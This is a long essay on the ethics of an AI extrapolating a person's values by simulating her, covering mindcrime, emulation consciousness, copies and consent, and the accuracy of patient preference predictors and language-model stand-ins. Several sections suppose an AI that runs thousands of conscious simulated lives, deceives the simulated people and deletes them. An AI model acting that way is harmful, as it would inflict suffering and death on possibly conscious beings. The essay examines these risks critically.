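A whole-brain emulation is a program that reproduces the causal workings of a brain down to a chosen level of detail. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively hold that an accurate enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, because consciousness depends on the right computations and not on the material that carries them out. They reject the opposing views of the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block. Searle argued that someone could follow rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding Chinese, so running the right program can't be enough for understanding.

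They also reject integrated information theory, which allows a system to be very conscious or barely conscious regardless of its psychological abilities. They think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people talk about being conscious. If Leila's consciousness is part of the reason she says she is conscious, then a copy that says so for the same reasons is probably conscious too. Someone who thinks consciousness requires biology can reply that the reasons differ, because living cells produce Leila's words and a processor produces the copy's.

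Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise. The respondents' median estimate was an 88% chance that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences, and a 70% chance that machine learning systems could. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably contains too many people who already find digital minds likely or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which only 36% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, though no rival view had more support. Functionalism is the view that most directly supports the possibility of conscious emulations.

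Nobody can emulate Leila today. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as still largely hypothetical. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) reports that researchers have only recently begun to simulate the whole brain of a worm with 302 neurons and can reproduce only some of its behaviour. But a very capable AI might build a detailed model of Leila without scanning her brain, so slow progress on emulation doesn't rule the problem out.

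### Mindcrime in an extrapolation

Nick Bostrom suggested the term "mindcrime" for moral harm that happens inside a computation, such as the suffering of conscious people whom an AI simulates. According to Arbital, an AI could commit mindcrime by modelling humans or alien civilisations in too much detail, containing conscious components, or creating conscious models of the AIs it could become. Extrapolating a person's values mainly risks modelling humans in too much detail.

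Bradley and Saad illustrate the possible wrongs with the story of Emma, an emulation that a fictional company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make her safe, the company puts her in virtual worlds, tricks her into thinking she has escaped, and exposes her to betrayal and bereavement. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory and adjusts her mind. Bradley and Saad argue that this wrongs her in ten ways. An AI that extrapolated Leila's values would have a different purpose, but the people it simulated might endure much of the same treatment.

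In some histories, a simulated Leila would lose a child or become seriously ill. Doctors may cause a patient pain for that patient's own benefit, but the simulated Leila would suffer for the benefit of a different Leila. To get realistic responses, the AI might also deceive her about her sister, her job and her whole world. Bradley and Saad point out that people treat far smaller lies, such as lying about military service for some benefit, as serious wrongs.

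The amnesia model, in which one evaluator lives many lives in turn, requires the AI to erase each life before the next begins. A simulated Leila would still wake up the next morning, but without fifty years of memories, friendships and changes in character, and the woman she had become would arguably have ceased to exist.

Forced reasoning could also be a wrong, although it isn't one of Bradley and Saad's ten. The company in their story does the opposite and gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her values. A model of Leila that has to study philosophy for ten years can't drop the course if she hates it, as a student could. The AI could change her so that she enjoyed it, but that would be close to what Bradley and Saad call brainwashing.

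Finally, the AI might delete the simulated person. Yudkowsky worries that an AI could test trillions of hypotheses about people, and that some of these hypotheses would be models that are themselves people "who die when they are disproven". An AI extrapolating someone's values might delete even an accurate model once it had recorded the simulated person's judgment.

Leila's simulated daughter is in a different position because she isn't a copy of anyone. If she is detailed enough to be conscious, the AI has created a child to find out how her mother feels about her. It could avoid this by playing the daughter's part itself. Bostrom and Shulman think a digital mind that is well off may play a character who suffers, as human actors do, provided the performance doesn't create a suffering character inside the actor. But if the AI played the daughter, the simulated Leila would spend years loving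 someone who doesn't exist.

### Fifty thousand years

If an AI simulates 1,000 histories of 50 years each for one person, and each contains one conscious evaluator, it creates 50,000 years of lived experience. If each history also contains a daughter, a sister and a partner simulated in equal detail throughout, the total is 200,000 years. With 1,000 histories for each of eight billion people, the evaluators alone would live through 400 trillion years.

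A faster computer wouldn't reduce these totals. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same computation in half the time produces the same amount of experience. At a million times normal speed, a simulated year would last about 32 seconds and all fifty years about 26 minutes. If a human supervisor noticed that a simulated Leila was miserable and took a minute to stop the program, Leila would stay miserable for almost two more simulated years.

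Arbital describes the possible harm as orders of magnitude worse than any tragedy in history, but still much smaller than losing humanity's entire future. If avoiding the harm would make a good future less likely, one option it lists is to ignore the problem until people begin to settle other stars. Yudkowsky allows that the future might outweigh even trillions of deaths, but says that anyone who would hesitate to kill a million people with a nuclear weapon should hesitate here too. The argument for ignoring mindcrime has some force if an extrapolation is needed to prevent human extinction, but none if the purpose is to help Leila decide whether to have a child.

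### Whether identical copies count separately

The total of 50,000 years is right only if every history counts in full. Bostrom and Shulman would count even exact duplicates, because they hold that running the same conscious program twice produces twice as much experience, other things being equal.

*The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post by Wei Dai, presents a case that seems to count against this. Suppose you live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it are running in different places. The operators are short of money, and can either shut down 99 copies or take a gamble with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average, one copy survives either way, so someone who adds up the value of each copy would be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one copy for certain, and expects most people to agree. His intuition is that extra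 copies add little value as long as one survives, although he admits he can't fit this into a general theory.

A commenter replied that the choice looks less obvious if another 50 copies are certain to survive elsewhere. Another commenter reported Bostrom's argument that torturing someone is no less wrong when an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else. This seems right, because if duplicates never counted, an AI that had already tortured one simulated Leila could run the identical program again without doing further harm, which is very hard to believe. Bostrom's argument is compatible with some of Dai's intuition, since someone might care mainly that a certain life continues somewhere, so that losing one of its copies matters little.

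Extrapolation can largely avoid the dispute, because a duplicate history provides no new information. Suppose all 1,000 histories are the same for their first ten years. The AI could run those years once, save the result, and start 1,000 different forty-year histories from it. The total would fall from 50,000 simulated years to 40,010, and Leila would live through the shared years only once.

If two simulated Leilas live very similar lives and grieve for almost identical daughters, it still seems reasonable to count their grief twice, just as we would count two toothaches if human twins had almost identical ones. One commenter suggested instead that an additional copy matters only to the extent that it contains different information.

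### Consent that a copy remembers giving

Suppose Leila agrees on Monday to let the AI copy her mind overnight, and on Tuesday her copy wakes up remembering the agreement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances of a digital mind might share rights and responsibilities, much as a person remains responsible for what she did earlier in life. On that view, Monday's agreement might also count as the copy's. But *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey report on preserving people for possible revival, notes that some supporters of emulation think each branch immediately becomes a distinct person whose termination would be a death. If they are right, Leila agreed to something that would happen to a different person.

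A volunteer can ordinarily leave an experiment she agreed to join, so even if the copy inherits Leila's consent, she should also inherit the right to withdraw. Asking her when she first wakes up whether she wants to leave would reveal little, because she would still have Leila's opinions. One respondent in the biostasis survey observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would, by definition, be enthusiastic too.

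It also matters what Leila imagined on Monday. She may have pictured herself reading the results over breakfast, but the procedure would also create 1,000 copies of her living in simulations. Before copying her, the AI should ask whether she would still agree if she expected to wake up as one of the 1,000.

The remembered consent becomes weaker as the copy's life diverges from Leila's. After an hour it still expresses what the copy wants, but after ten years she may have a daughter and no interest in the question the AI created her to answer. If the AI has hidden the truth from her, it could stop the simulation once every simulated year, explain everything, and ask whether she wants to continue. If she agreed to continue and to forget the conversation, it could resume the simulation. This would be much better than relying on an old memory of consent, but telling a mother that her daughter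 exists only in a computer would be cruel.

An AI could also manufacture agreement by adjusting the copies until they said yes, or by making 1,000 copies of the most compliant one. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect digital minds in such cases. Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent that results from earlier deception or brainwashing. Leila's own agreement on Monday also couldn't count as consent from a simulated daughter.

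### Ending, pausing or continuing

When a history is over and the AI has its verdict, it can delete the simulated Leila, save her in a paused state, or let her life continue.

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg says death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and always irreversibly stops a person's experience and identity. An emulation could have a "partial death", losing only its most recent memories when someone restores it from a backup. Deleting an hour-old copy of Leila might be like this, since the original Leila has all but an hour of the copy's memories. Once the copy has lived for fifty years, the original is no longer a useful backup, because she has never met the copy's friends or raised the copy's daughter, and she may not share the copy's values.

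The AI might say that deletion spares the copy further misery. Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence for the company that made Emma, and point out that it can't support a broader argument that the company treated Emma acceptably. If the copy's life is bad enough to justify ending it, someone has to explain why the AI gave her that life, and if her life is good, deleting her takes away something valuable.

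A paused Leila doesn't suffer or get bored. Arbital suggests storing simulated people instead of discarding them. Bostrom and Shulman propose saving early AIs so that people can compensate them later, when it is safer. But if nobody ever restarts a stored mind, the result for that person is the same as deletion. Pausing Leila protects her interests only if somebody has set aside the resources to run her again.

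Letting her life continue is the most generous option if she is happy, but it is expensive and by itself would continue the deception. If she learned the truth and wanted to talk to the original Leila, her simulation would have to slow down to normal speed. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's work raises the question of whether emulations would therefore have a right to live in real time. Pausing is the best default because it keeps the other options open, but the AI's operators should arrange to pay for her future before they start the first history.

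### Precautions under uncertainty

People can decide how careful to be without first settling the debate about consciousness. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) describes two standards. Jonathan Birch and his colleagues proposed that decisions about an animal should take its sentience into account whenever there is a realistic possibility that it is sentient, an approach that informed Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long have argued that even a probability of around one in 1,000 warrants moral consideration when the potential harms are severe.

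If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulated Leilas are all conscious, the expected amount of lived experience is 50,000 ÷ 1,000, or 50 years. A person deciding whether to run the simulations should therefore be roughly as careful as if they were certain to create one fifty-year life. One objection is that a probability this small is little more than a guess, and that such a low threshold would protect many programs that feel nothing. This objection is stronger for a questionnaire-based imitation of Leila than for a detailed emulation, which most of Caviola and Saad's experts gave far better odds of being conscious.

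*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposed a principle of analogy for emulated animals: roughly, that one should treat a simulated mouse as one should treat a real mouse. Applied to people, the principle would prohibit a researcher from giving a simulated Leila a bereavement that no ethics committee would allow for the real one.

Other proposals would restrict what people may create. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for digital minds and a possible ban on simulating living people without their consent. The ban would protect the real Leila, but not her copies if she consented. Bostrom and Shulman think people should try not to make minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to have been made. They would also allow inspections of private computers, perhaps by a digital inspector that reports any crimes and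 then forgets everything else.

Bradley and Saad would delay creating minds like Emma until people had resolved the ethical problems. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey had mixed views about a ban until 2040 on creating digital minds, but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters said it would allow time to prepare, while opponents worried that people would then create the first digital minds when more was at stake.

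### A test for things that are not people

It would be simpler if the AI could avoid simulating conscious people at all. Yudkowsky proposes a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies some programs as definitely not people. The test can fail to certify some programs that are not people, as long as it never certifies one that is a person.

| | Test certifies "not a person" | Test answers "don't know" |
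|---|---|---|
| The program is a person | Forbidden error | Acceptable answer |
| The program is not a person | Correct, and the AI may run it | Permitted error |

A permitted error, where a test fails to clear a model that isn't conscious, only prevents the AI from using a safe model, whereas a forbidden error, where a test clears a conscious one, could allow the AI to create and destroy people. Since permitted errors are tolerable, designers wouldn't need a complete theory of consciousness, only enough knowledge to rule it out in some cases. They could also combine several tests, and if none of them ever made a forbidden error, a model would need to pass only one.

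A test that always returned "don't know" would never make a forbidden error, but it would be useless. It is hard to certify programs complex enough to predict people, and Yudkowsky says he has no test that can do this. Certifying a whole category of programs is dangerous, because many kinds of program can imitate any other. Arbital's example is a simulation of gravity, which looks harmless but could contain objects arranged into a computer that runs a person.

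The AI's search for accurate models makes this worse. Suppose a test is wrong about only one program in a million. If the AI picked certified programs at random, it would rarely run a person. But it picks the program that predicts Leila best, which may well be a person the test missed. The test must also avoid running a program in enough detail to create the person it is meant to detect.

### Asking the AI to solve the problem

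One reader of *Nonperson Predicates* asked why Yudkowsky couldn't let the AI work out which programs are people. He answered that the AI would have to understand consciousness without ever simulating anything conscious. Arbital calls this a "development-order issue". The AI would need to know which programs are people before it could safely investigate the question. For example, it might predict what humans would conclude after thinking about personhood for a thousand years, but making that prediction could involve simulating people who think about it for that long.

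In the comments on Arbital, a commenter Yudkowsky calls Paul, evidently the AI researcher Paul Christiano, doubts that the problem is so serious. He argues that an AI wouldn't need to understand Yudkowsky's ideal views perfectly to realise that he would object to a literal simulation of himself thinking for a thousand years. It could avoid the worst cases and ask people about the doubtful ones. Yudkowsky replies that an AI could have many recordings of him talking about consciousness and still be confused about how to apply his words to computer programs. He expects learning to do this well to be nearly as hard as building a safe AI.

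Christiano's reply works well against the most obvious mindcrimes. Any AI that could plan 1,000 detailed lives for Leila could presumably work out that it should ask someone first. The reply works less well for the simplified models of her that an AI would most want to use, because the people it asked wouldn't know whether running those was wrong either.

### Extrapolating without creating anyone

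Yudkowsky had already addressed the problem in the 2004 essay, when readers asked what would happen if accurate models of people had to be people. He points out that humans imagine one another approximately without creating anyone. An AI that did the same might not be able to predict one person very precisely, but it could still predict large groups reliably. For example, it might be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of humanity agreeing with some proposition. He thinks this might be enough for the emergency help he wants coherent extrapolated volition to provide.

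It would be much less useful to Leila. If about 80% of humanity would agree with something, she still doesn't know whether she would be among them.

Yudkowsky concedes that a ban on conscious simulations might also bias the results, prevent the extrapolation from starting, or block it on particular moral questions, including which simulations are conscious. Bias is probably the hardest of these to detect. A model that feels nothing might predict Leila's views about money and fairness quite well but underestimate how much she would love a child. If it made the same mistake about everyone, averaging over eight billion people wouldn't correct it. He called this possibility worrying and told his readers to ask him again in a year.

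## Predicting a real person's choices without simulating a life

Relatives and doctors often have to work out, without simulating anyone, what a patient would choose. When a patient can't decide about her own treatment and has left no instructions, a relative usually decides for her, and most American states tell the relative to choose what the patient would have chosen. Ethicists call this standard substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a factual question, what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she were able to, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer.

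Answering the factual question requires only a very short extrapolation. It means imagining the patient able to decide again and informed about her condition, but without another fifty years of growing up. If people or programs can't answer the question reliably, they are unlikely to do better with the longer extrapolations Yudkowsky has in mind.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a relative predicted her choice correctly, so they put hypothetical cases to people who can still answer. In one case, patients imagine that they have been in a coma for months after a stroke and will probably not wake up. They say whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stops, and a relative separately predicts their answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007)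 reports the results of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates in those studies were right 79% of the time about what treatment the patient would want in her current health, but only 58% of the time about what she would want if she had dementia, a condition further from the life they had seen her lead. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin. Discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy either, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a small 1994 study in which it did.

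High accuracy in predicting a patient's choices may reflect little knowledge of the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates for 200 patients predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. They were right in 96% of cases, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been right in 97.5%. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused.

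### Predicting from similar people

If relatives mostly know what people in general want, a statistical rule might predict a patient's choices as well as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a very simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

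The rule took no account of who the patient was. In a national survey that Shalowitz and colleagues cite, 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule predicts that choice for everyone in such a coma, so it is wrong about every patient who would want to be kept alive, even though its average accuracy is 78.5%.

Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a more refined version, the Patient Preference Predictor, in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values, experiences and treatment preferences, then use the correlations to predict what an incapacitated patient would probably want.

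In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose predicting a patient's choices with a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, medical records, questionnaire answers or past treatment decisions, instead of relying on group statistics. Their example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most women like her might refuse it, but her own writing might suggest that she would accept.

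This personalized predictor is still mostly a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The closest work is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Its models were right in up to 70.6% of cases and predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. Two of its researchers, Starke and Jox, had earlier criticised the personalized proposal as too optimistic.

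### Whose reasons, and whose permission

Some critics object to these predictors even if they are accurate. In the strongest version of the objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, a decision made for someone should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have used herself. S's age and insurance status may predict her choice, but the fact that women of 26 tend to refuse feeding tubes wouldn't have been her reason for refusing one. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* makes the same objection to population predictors and is equally critical of personalized ones.

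A predictor that uses S's own words partly answers this. Critics reply that a machine still can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues think this holds a program to a higher standard than a husband, who may correctly report what his wife said last month without understanding why she said it. That is true, but the husband is repeating something she said. A predictor is most useful on questions she never addressed, and for those it helps to know how it reached its answer. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues suggest that it could cite evidence for people to check, such as an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in a condition like that of his friend's father.

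A patient may also care how others find out what she wants. The philosopher Jakob Mainz raises this objection, and Earp and colleagues answer that people should choose in advance whether to have a predictor, which data it may use and how much weight to give it. This is a good answer for people who make those choices, but the patients who most need a predictor are those who left no instructions about their care, and many of them won't have left any about predictors either. For these patients, Earp and colleagues list several options, including asking the family for permission, using only public information and making no prediction, but don't choose between them. Using the predictor to estimate whether the patient would have objected to it would be circular in the same way as using hypothetical consent to authorise an extrapolation.

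*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for incapacitated patients. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but a common theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to what was best for the patient, so a more accurate predictor would not change their minds.

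### Language models that answer as a particular person

Outside medicine, researchers have tested whether a language model can predict a particular person's answers to hundreds of questions. In the best-known test, begun in 2024, an AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for two hours about their life. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 paper on AI copies of personalities, reports that the models in the original study reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

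The 85% is a ratio, but people can easily mistake it for the share of answers the model got right. The current version of the study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and reports the raw percentages.

| How the answer was predicted | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
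| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Model given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model given the same material and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives about 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure. The table shows more clearly that the interview and survey improved on a guess that ignores the individual by about 13 percentage points. That is a substantial improvement, since people themselves improve on that guess by only about 20 points.

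The models did much worse at predicting behaviour. Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The best-informed model had two hours of each person's life story and a long questionnaire, and its predictions were off by 0.29 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28, so the personal information did not help.

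#### Individuals and averages

Other tests have been less encouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built stand-ins for 1,784 people from their answers to more than 500 questions, then ran both the people and their stand-ins through 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the stand-ins scored 0.748. Models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The correlation between people's answers and their stand-ins' was weak, at about 0.20 for a typical question.

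*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model standing in for a person can score well while capturing little about that person. Suppose people rate jazz at 50 out of 100 on average, and Leila rates it at 80, a deviation of 30. Most people's ratings are fairly close to the average, so a model that predicts 50 for everyone will usually be nearly right. Testing whether a model captures anything specific to Leila requires checking whether it predicts her deviation.

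Across four datasets, the models' predictions accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in these deviations. In one dataset, the same people had answered the same questions twice, so Ahn and colleagues could test whether the deviations were mostly noise from careless answers or changes of mind. About 61% of the variation was stable across the two occasions, and the model predicted about 5%. Most of what the model missed was therefore something lasting about the people.

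They also found that a model can get better at imitating a population while getting worse at imitating the individuals in it. Training one model on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but its ability to predict how a particular person would differ from the average on a particular question fell by more than half. Someone using these models to estimate what humanity wants might welcome the wider spread, but Leila would care about the loss of accuracy for individuals.

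Park and colleagues may have gotten better results partly because their model was newer, but the questions probably mattered too. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one scored question in ten and some basis for inferring about four in ten more, and the model also saw each person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The stand-ins that Peng and colleagues tested had to answer questions about unfamiliar subjects. Ahn and colleagues likewise found that one model recovered almost nothing about individuals except on policy questions, where it recovered far more. A stand-in seems to do best when the person has already answered similar questions, so questions about lives she has never led are likely to be among the hardest for it.

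### Two models that match every answer

A model could correctly predict all of a person's current answers and still be wrong about what they would choose after learning or living through more. Suppose a hospital asks Leila forty questions about emergencies, and she refuses every treatment that would save her life but leave her unable to walk. Engineers build two models of her, both of which assign a value of 0 to death and 40 to survival with a full recovery.

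In the walking model, being unable to walk matters to Leila in itself, which takes off 60 points. She therefore rates surviving without being able to walk at 40 − 60 = −20, and refuses.

In the independence model, she minds depending on other people, which would take off 80 points. She believes that someone who can't walk has a 75% chance of becoming dependent, so the expected loss is 0.75 × 80 = 60. She again rates survival at −20 and refuses. Both models match all forty answers and give the same estimates of how strongly she holds them.

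If Leila's real chance of becoming dependent were only 10% and she learned this, the independence model would rate survival at 40 − 8 = 32 and predict that she would accept treatment. The walking model would still predict that she would refuse. Another forty questions like the first would not help the hospital choose between the models, because they would all leave her mistaken belief in place. The hospital would have to ask her what she would want if she could expect to keep her independence.

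That question wouldn't expose every difference between models. An adaptation model could make the same predictions as the walking model about everything Leila would say today, but also predict that a year of using a wheelchair would make her mind it much less, so that it took off 10 points instead of 60.

| Her rating of survival without walking | Now | Told she would probably stay independent | After a year of using a wheelchair |
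|---|---|---|---|
| Walking model | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Independence model | −20 | 32 | 32 |
| Adaptation model | −20 | −20 | 30 |

Leila could tell the hospital whether she expects to adapt, but she would only be guessing. Her verdict after the year would hardly distinguish the independence model from the adaptation model, since both predict that she would be glad to be alive. But the models differ on what she wants now. If the independence model is right, she has been refusing treatment because of a factual mistake, whereas the adaptation model implies that she would come to value a life she now rejects. Substituted judgment is supposed to follow the values a patient held when she could last decide for herself, so it could support treating Leila only if the independence model is right.

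Doctors can't avoid this problem by waiting for patients to recover. Earp and colleagues point out that a patient who wakes up may answer differently than she would have before, particularly if the illness has transformed her. They suggest comparing predictions with what people say shortly before losing capacity and again after recovering it, which would at least show how often the two answers differ.

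### Inferring values from other values

The first two models disagree about why Leila wants to be able to walk. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this sort of information would allow an AI to predict values that people have never expressed. He calls the difficulty of doing so the value generalization problem. An AI may be right about every value a person has shown it and still be unable to predict her others. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he would certainly prefer not to have one there.

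People solve such problems easily. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health, which he presumably values. An AI could likewise infer one value from another. In another of his examples, Miriam wants a flu vaccine because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose she rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes the vaccine would cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Her expected loss would fall from 10 to 4, so the vaccine is worth 6 to her. If she learned she was already immune, it would be worth nothing to her.

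A simple ranking of Miriam's preferences would put being vaccinated above being unvaccinated without recording why, so it couldn't predict that change. A list of Leila's forty refusals has the same limitation. An AI that represented her reasons could look for a question that would show whether she values walking or independence, without simulating a year of anyone's life.

The method is less useful for the adaptation model, in which experience changes what Leila cares about for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx defines someone's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it "if they encountered it". That works for a scorpion, because most people would judge it the same way before and after encountering it. But Leila might hate using a wheelchair in the first week and be content after a year, and the definition doesn't specify which judgement counts.

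He also leaves open what an AI should do for someone who values smoking only because of a false belief that it is almost harmless. The AI can tell a conscious smoker the facts, but if the smoker is unconscious, somebody has to decide whether to follow her mistaken preference or the corrected one. Correcting it seems right, because a good doctor would have told her the facts before asking for her decision.

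### Predicting how people change their minds

Experiments can partly answer whether a stand-in can predict the effect of learning more. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, simulated a deliberative poll (an exercise like America in One Room) that South Korea held in 2017 on two nuclear reactors. Their stand-ins, built from the first survey records of 498 real respondents, reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed.

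Related experiments suggest one reason. When Jang and colleagues had groups of six simulated citizens debate policy questions for three rounds, between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, and their discussions looked respectful and well argued. The researchers then ran the same simulated citizens alone, each seeing only its own earlier remarks. In five of the six language models tested, the balance of opinion ended up nearly the same as after the group debates, so much of the apparent persuasion did not depend on hearing anyone else's arguments. Far fewer simulated citizens changed sides when the program gave them a one-line reminder of their starting position.

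*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found a different fault when it compared people who saw other participants' opinions with stand-ins for the same people. The stand-ins were more likely to conform. So a simulated Leila might change her mind after a debate because of her own earlier remarks, or because everyone else in the room agreed, when neither would have changed the real Leila's mind. An engineer couldn't fix this just by making the stand-ins more stubborn, since that might make them even less responsive to good arguments.

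A better test would use surveys that follow the same people for years. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that these record how people's values and opinions change over their lives. Researchers could build stand-ins for women from the answers they gave before having children, ask the stand-ins what the women would say five years after a birth, and compare the predictions with the women's actual answers. They would also need to check whether the stand-ins predicted those answers better than the average change among new mothers did. A stand-in that passed would be much more useful to Leila than one that only matched her current opinions, though it would still only predict what she would say as a mother.

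### Reconstructing what happened and imagining what didn't

Kirfel, MacCoun and colleagues (2025) discuss similar problems in *When AI meets counterfactuals*, in a setting where part of the answer is easier to check. They consider AI systems that reconstruct a road accident in three dimensions from evidence such as CCTV footage, then simulate whether it would have happened if the driver had not been speeding. They want such systems to reconstruct events faithfully and to simulate the alternatives without perpetuating stereotypes. They also examine how the systems should present their results to users, and the ethical risks of relying on them in court.

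Footage can show how fast the car was going, and physics can predict how far it would have travelled after braking. But to predict whether this driver would have noticed a pedestrian sooner, the system has to fill a gap in the evidence, possibly with assumptions about drivers of his age or sex. Language-model stand-ins have the same weakness. Park and colleagues found that when a model had only a short self-description, its answers agreed more with a demographic prediction than with the actual person. With a long interview and survey answers, they agreed slightly more with the person. The researchers could see where the stereotype was wrong because the person had answered the same questions, but a counterfactual has no real answer to compare against, so nobody would notice the error.

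How a system presents its results matters for the same reason. A video of a crash that never happened can look as convincing as footage of a real one, and a language model's guess about a patient can sound as certain as a fact from her records. Earp and colleagues want their predictor's output to include a measure of confidence. Leila's family would find a percentage less useful than the assumption behind it. The hospital could tell them that she has always refused treatment that would leave her unable to walk, that she seems to have expected to lose her independence, and that nobody ever asked her what she would want if she could keep it.
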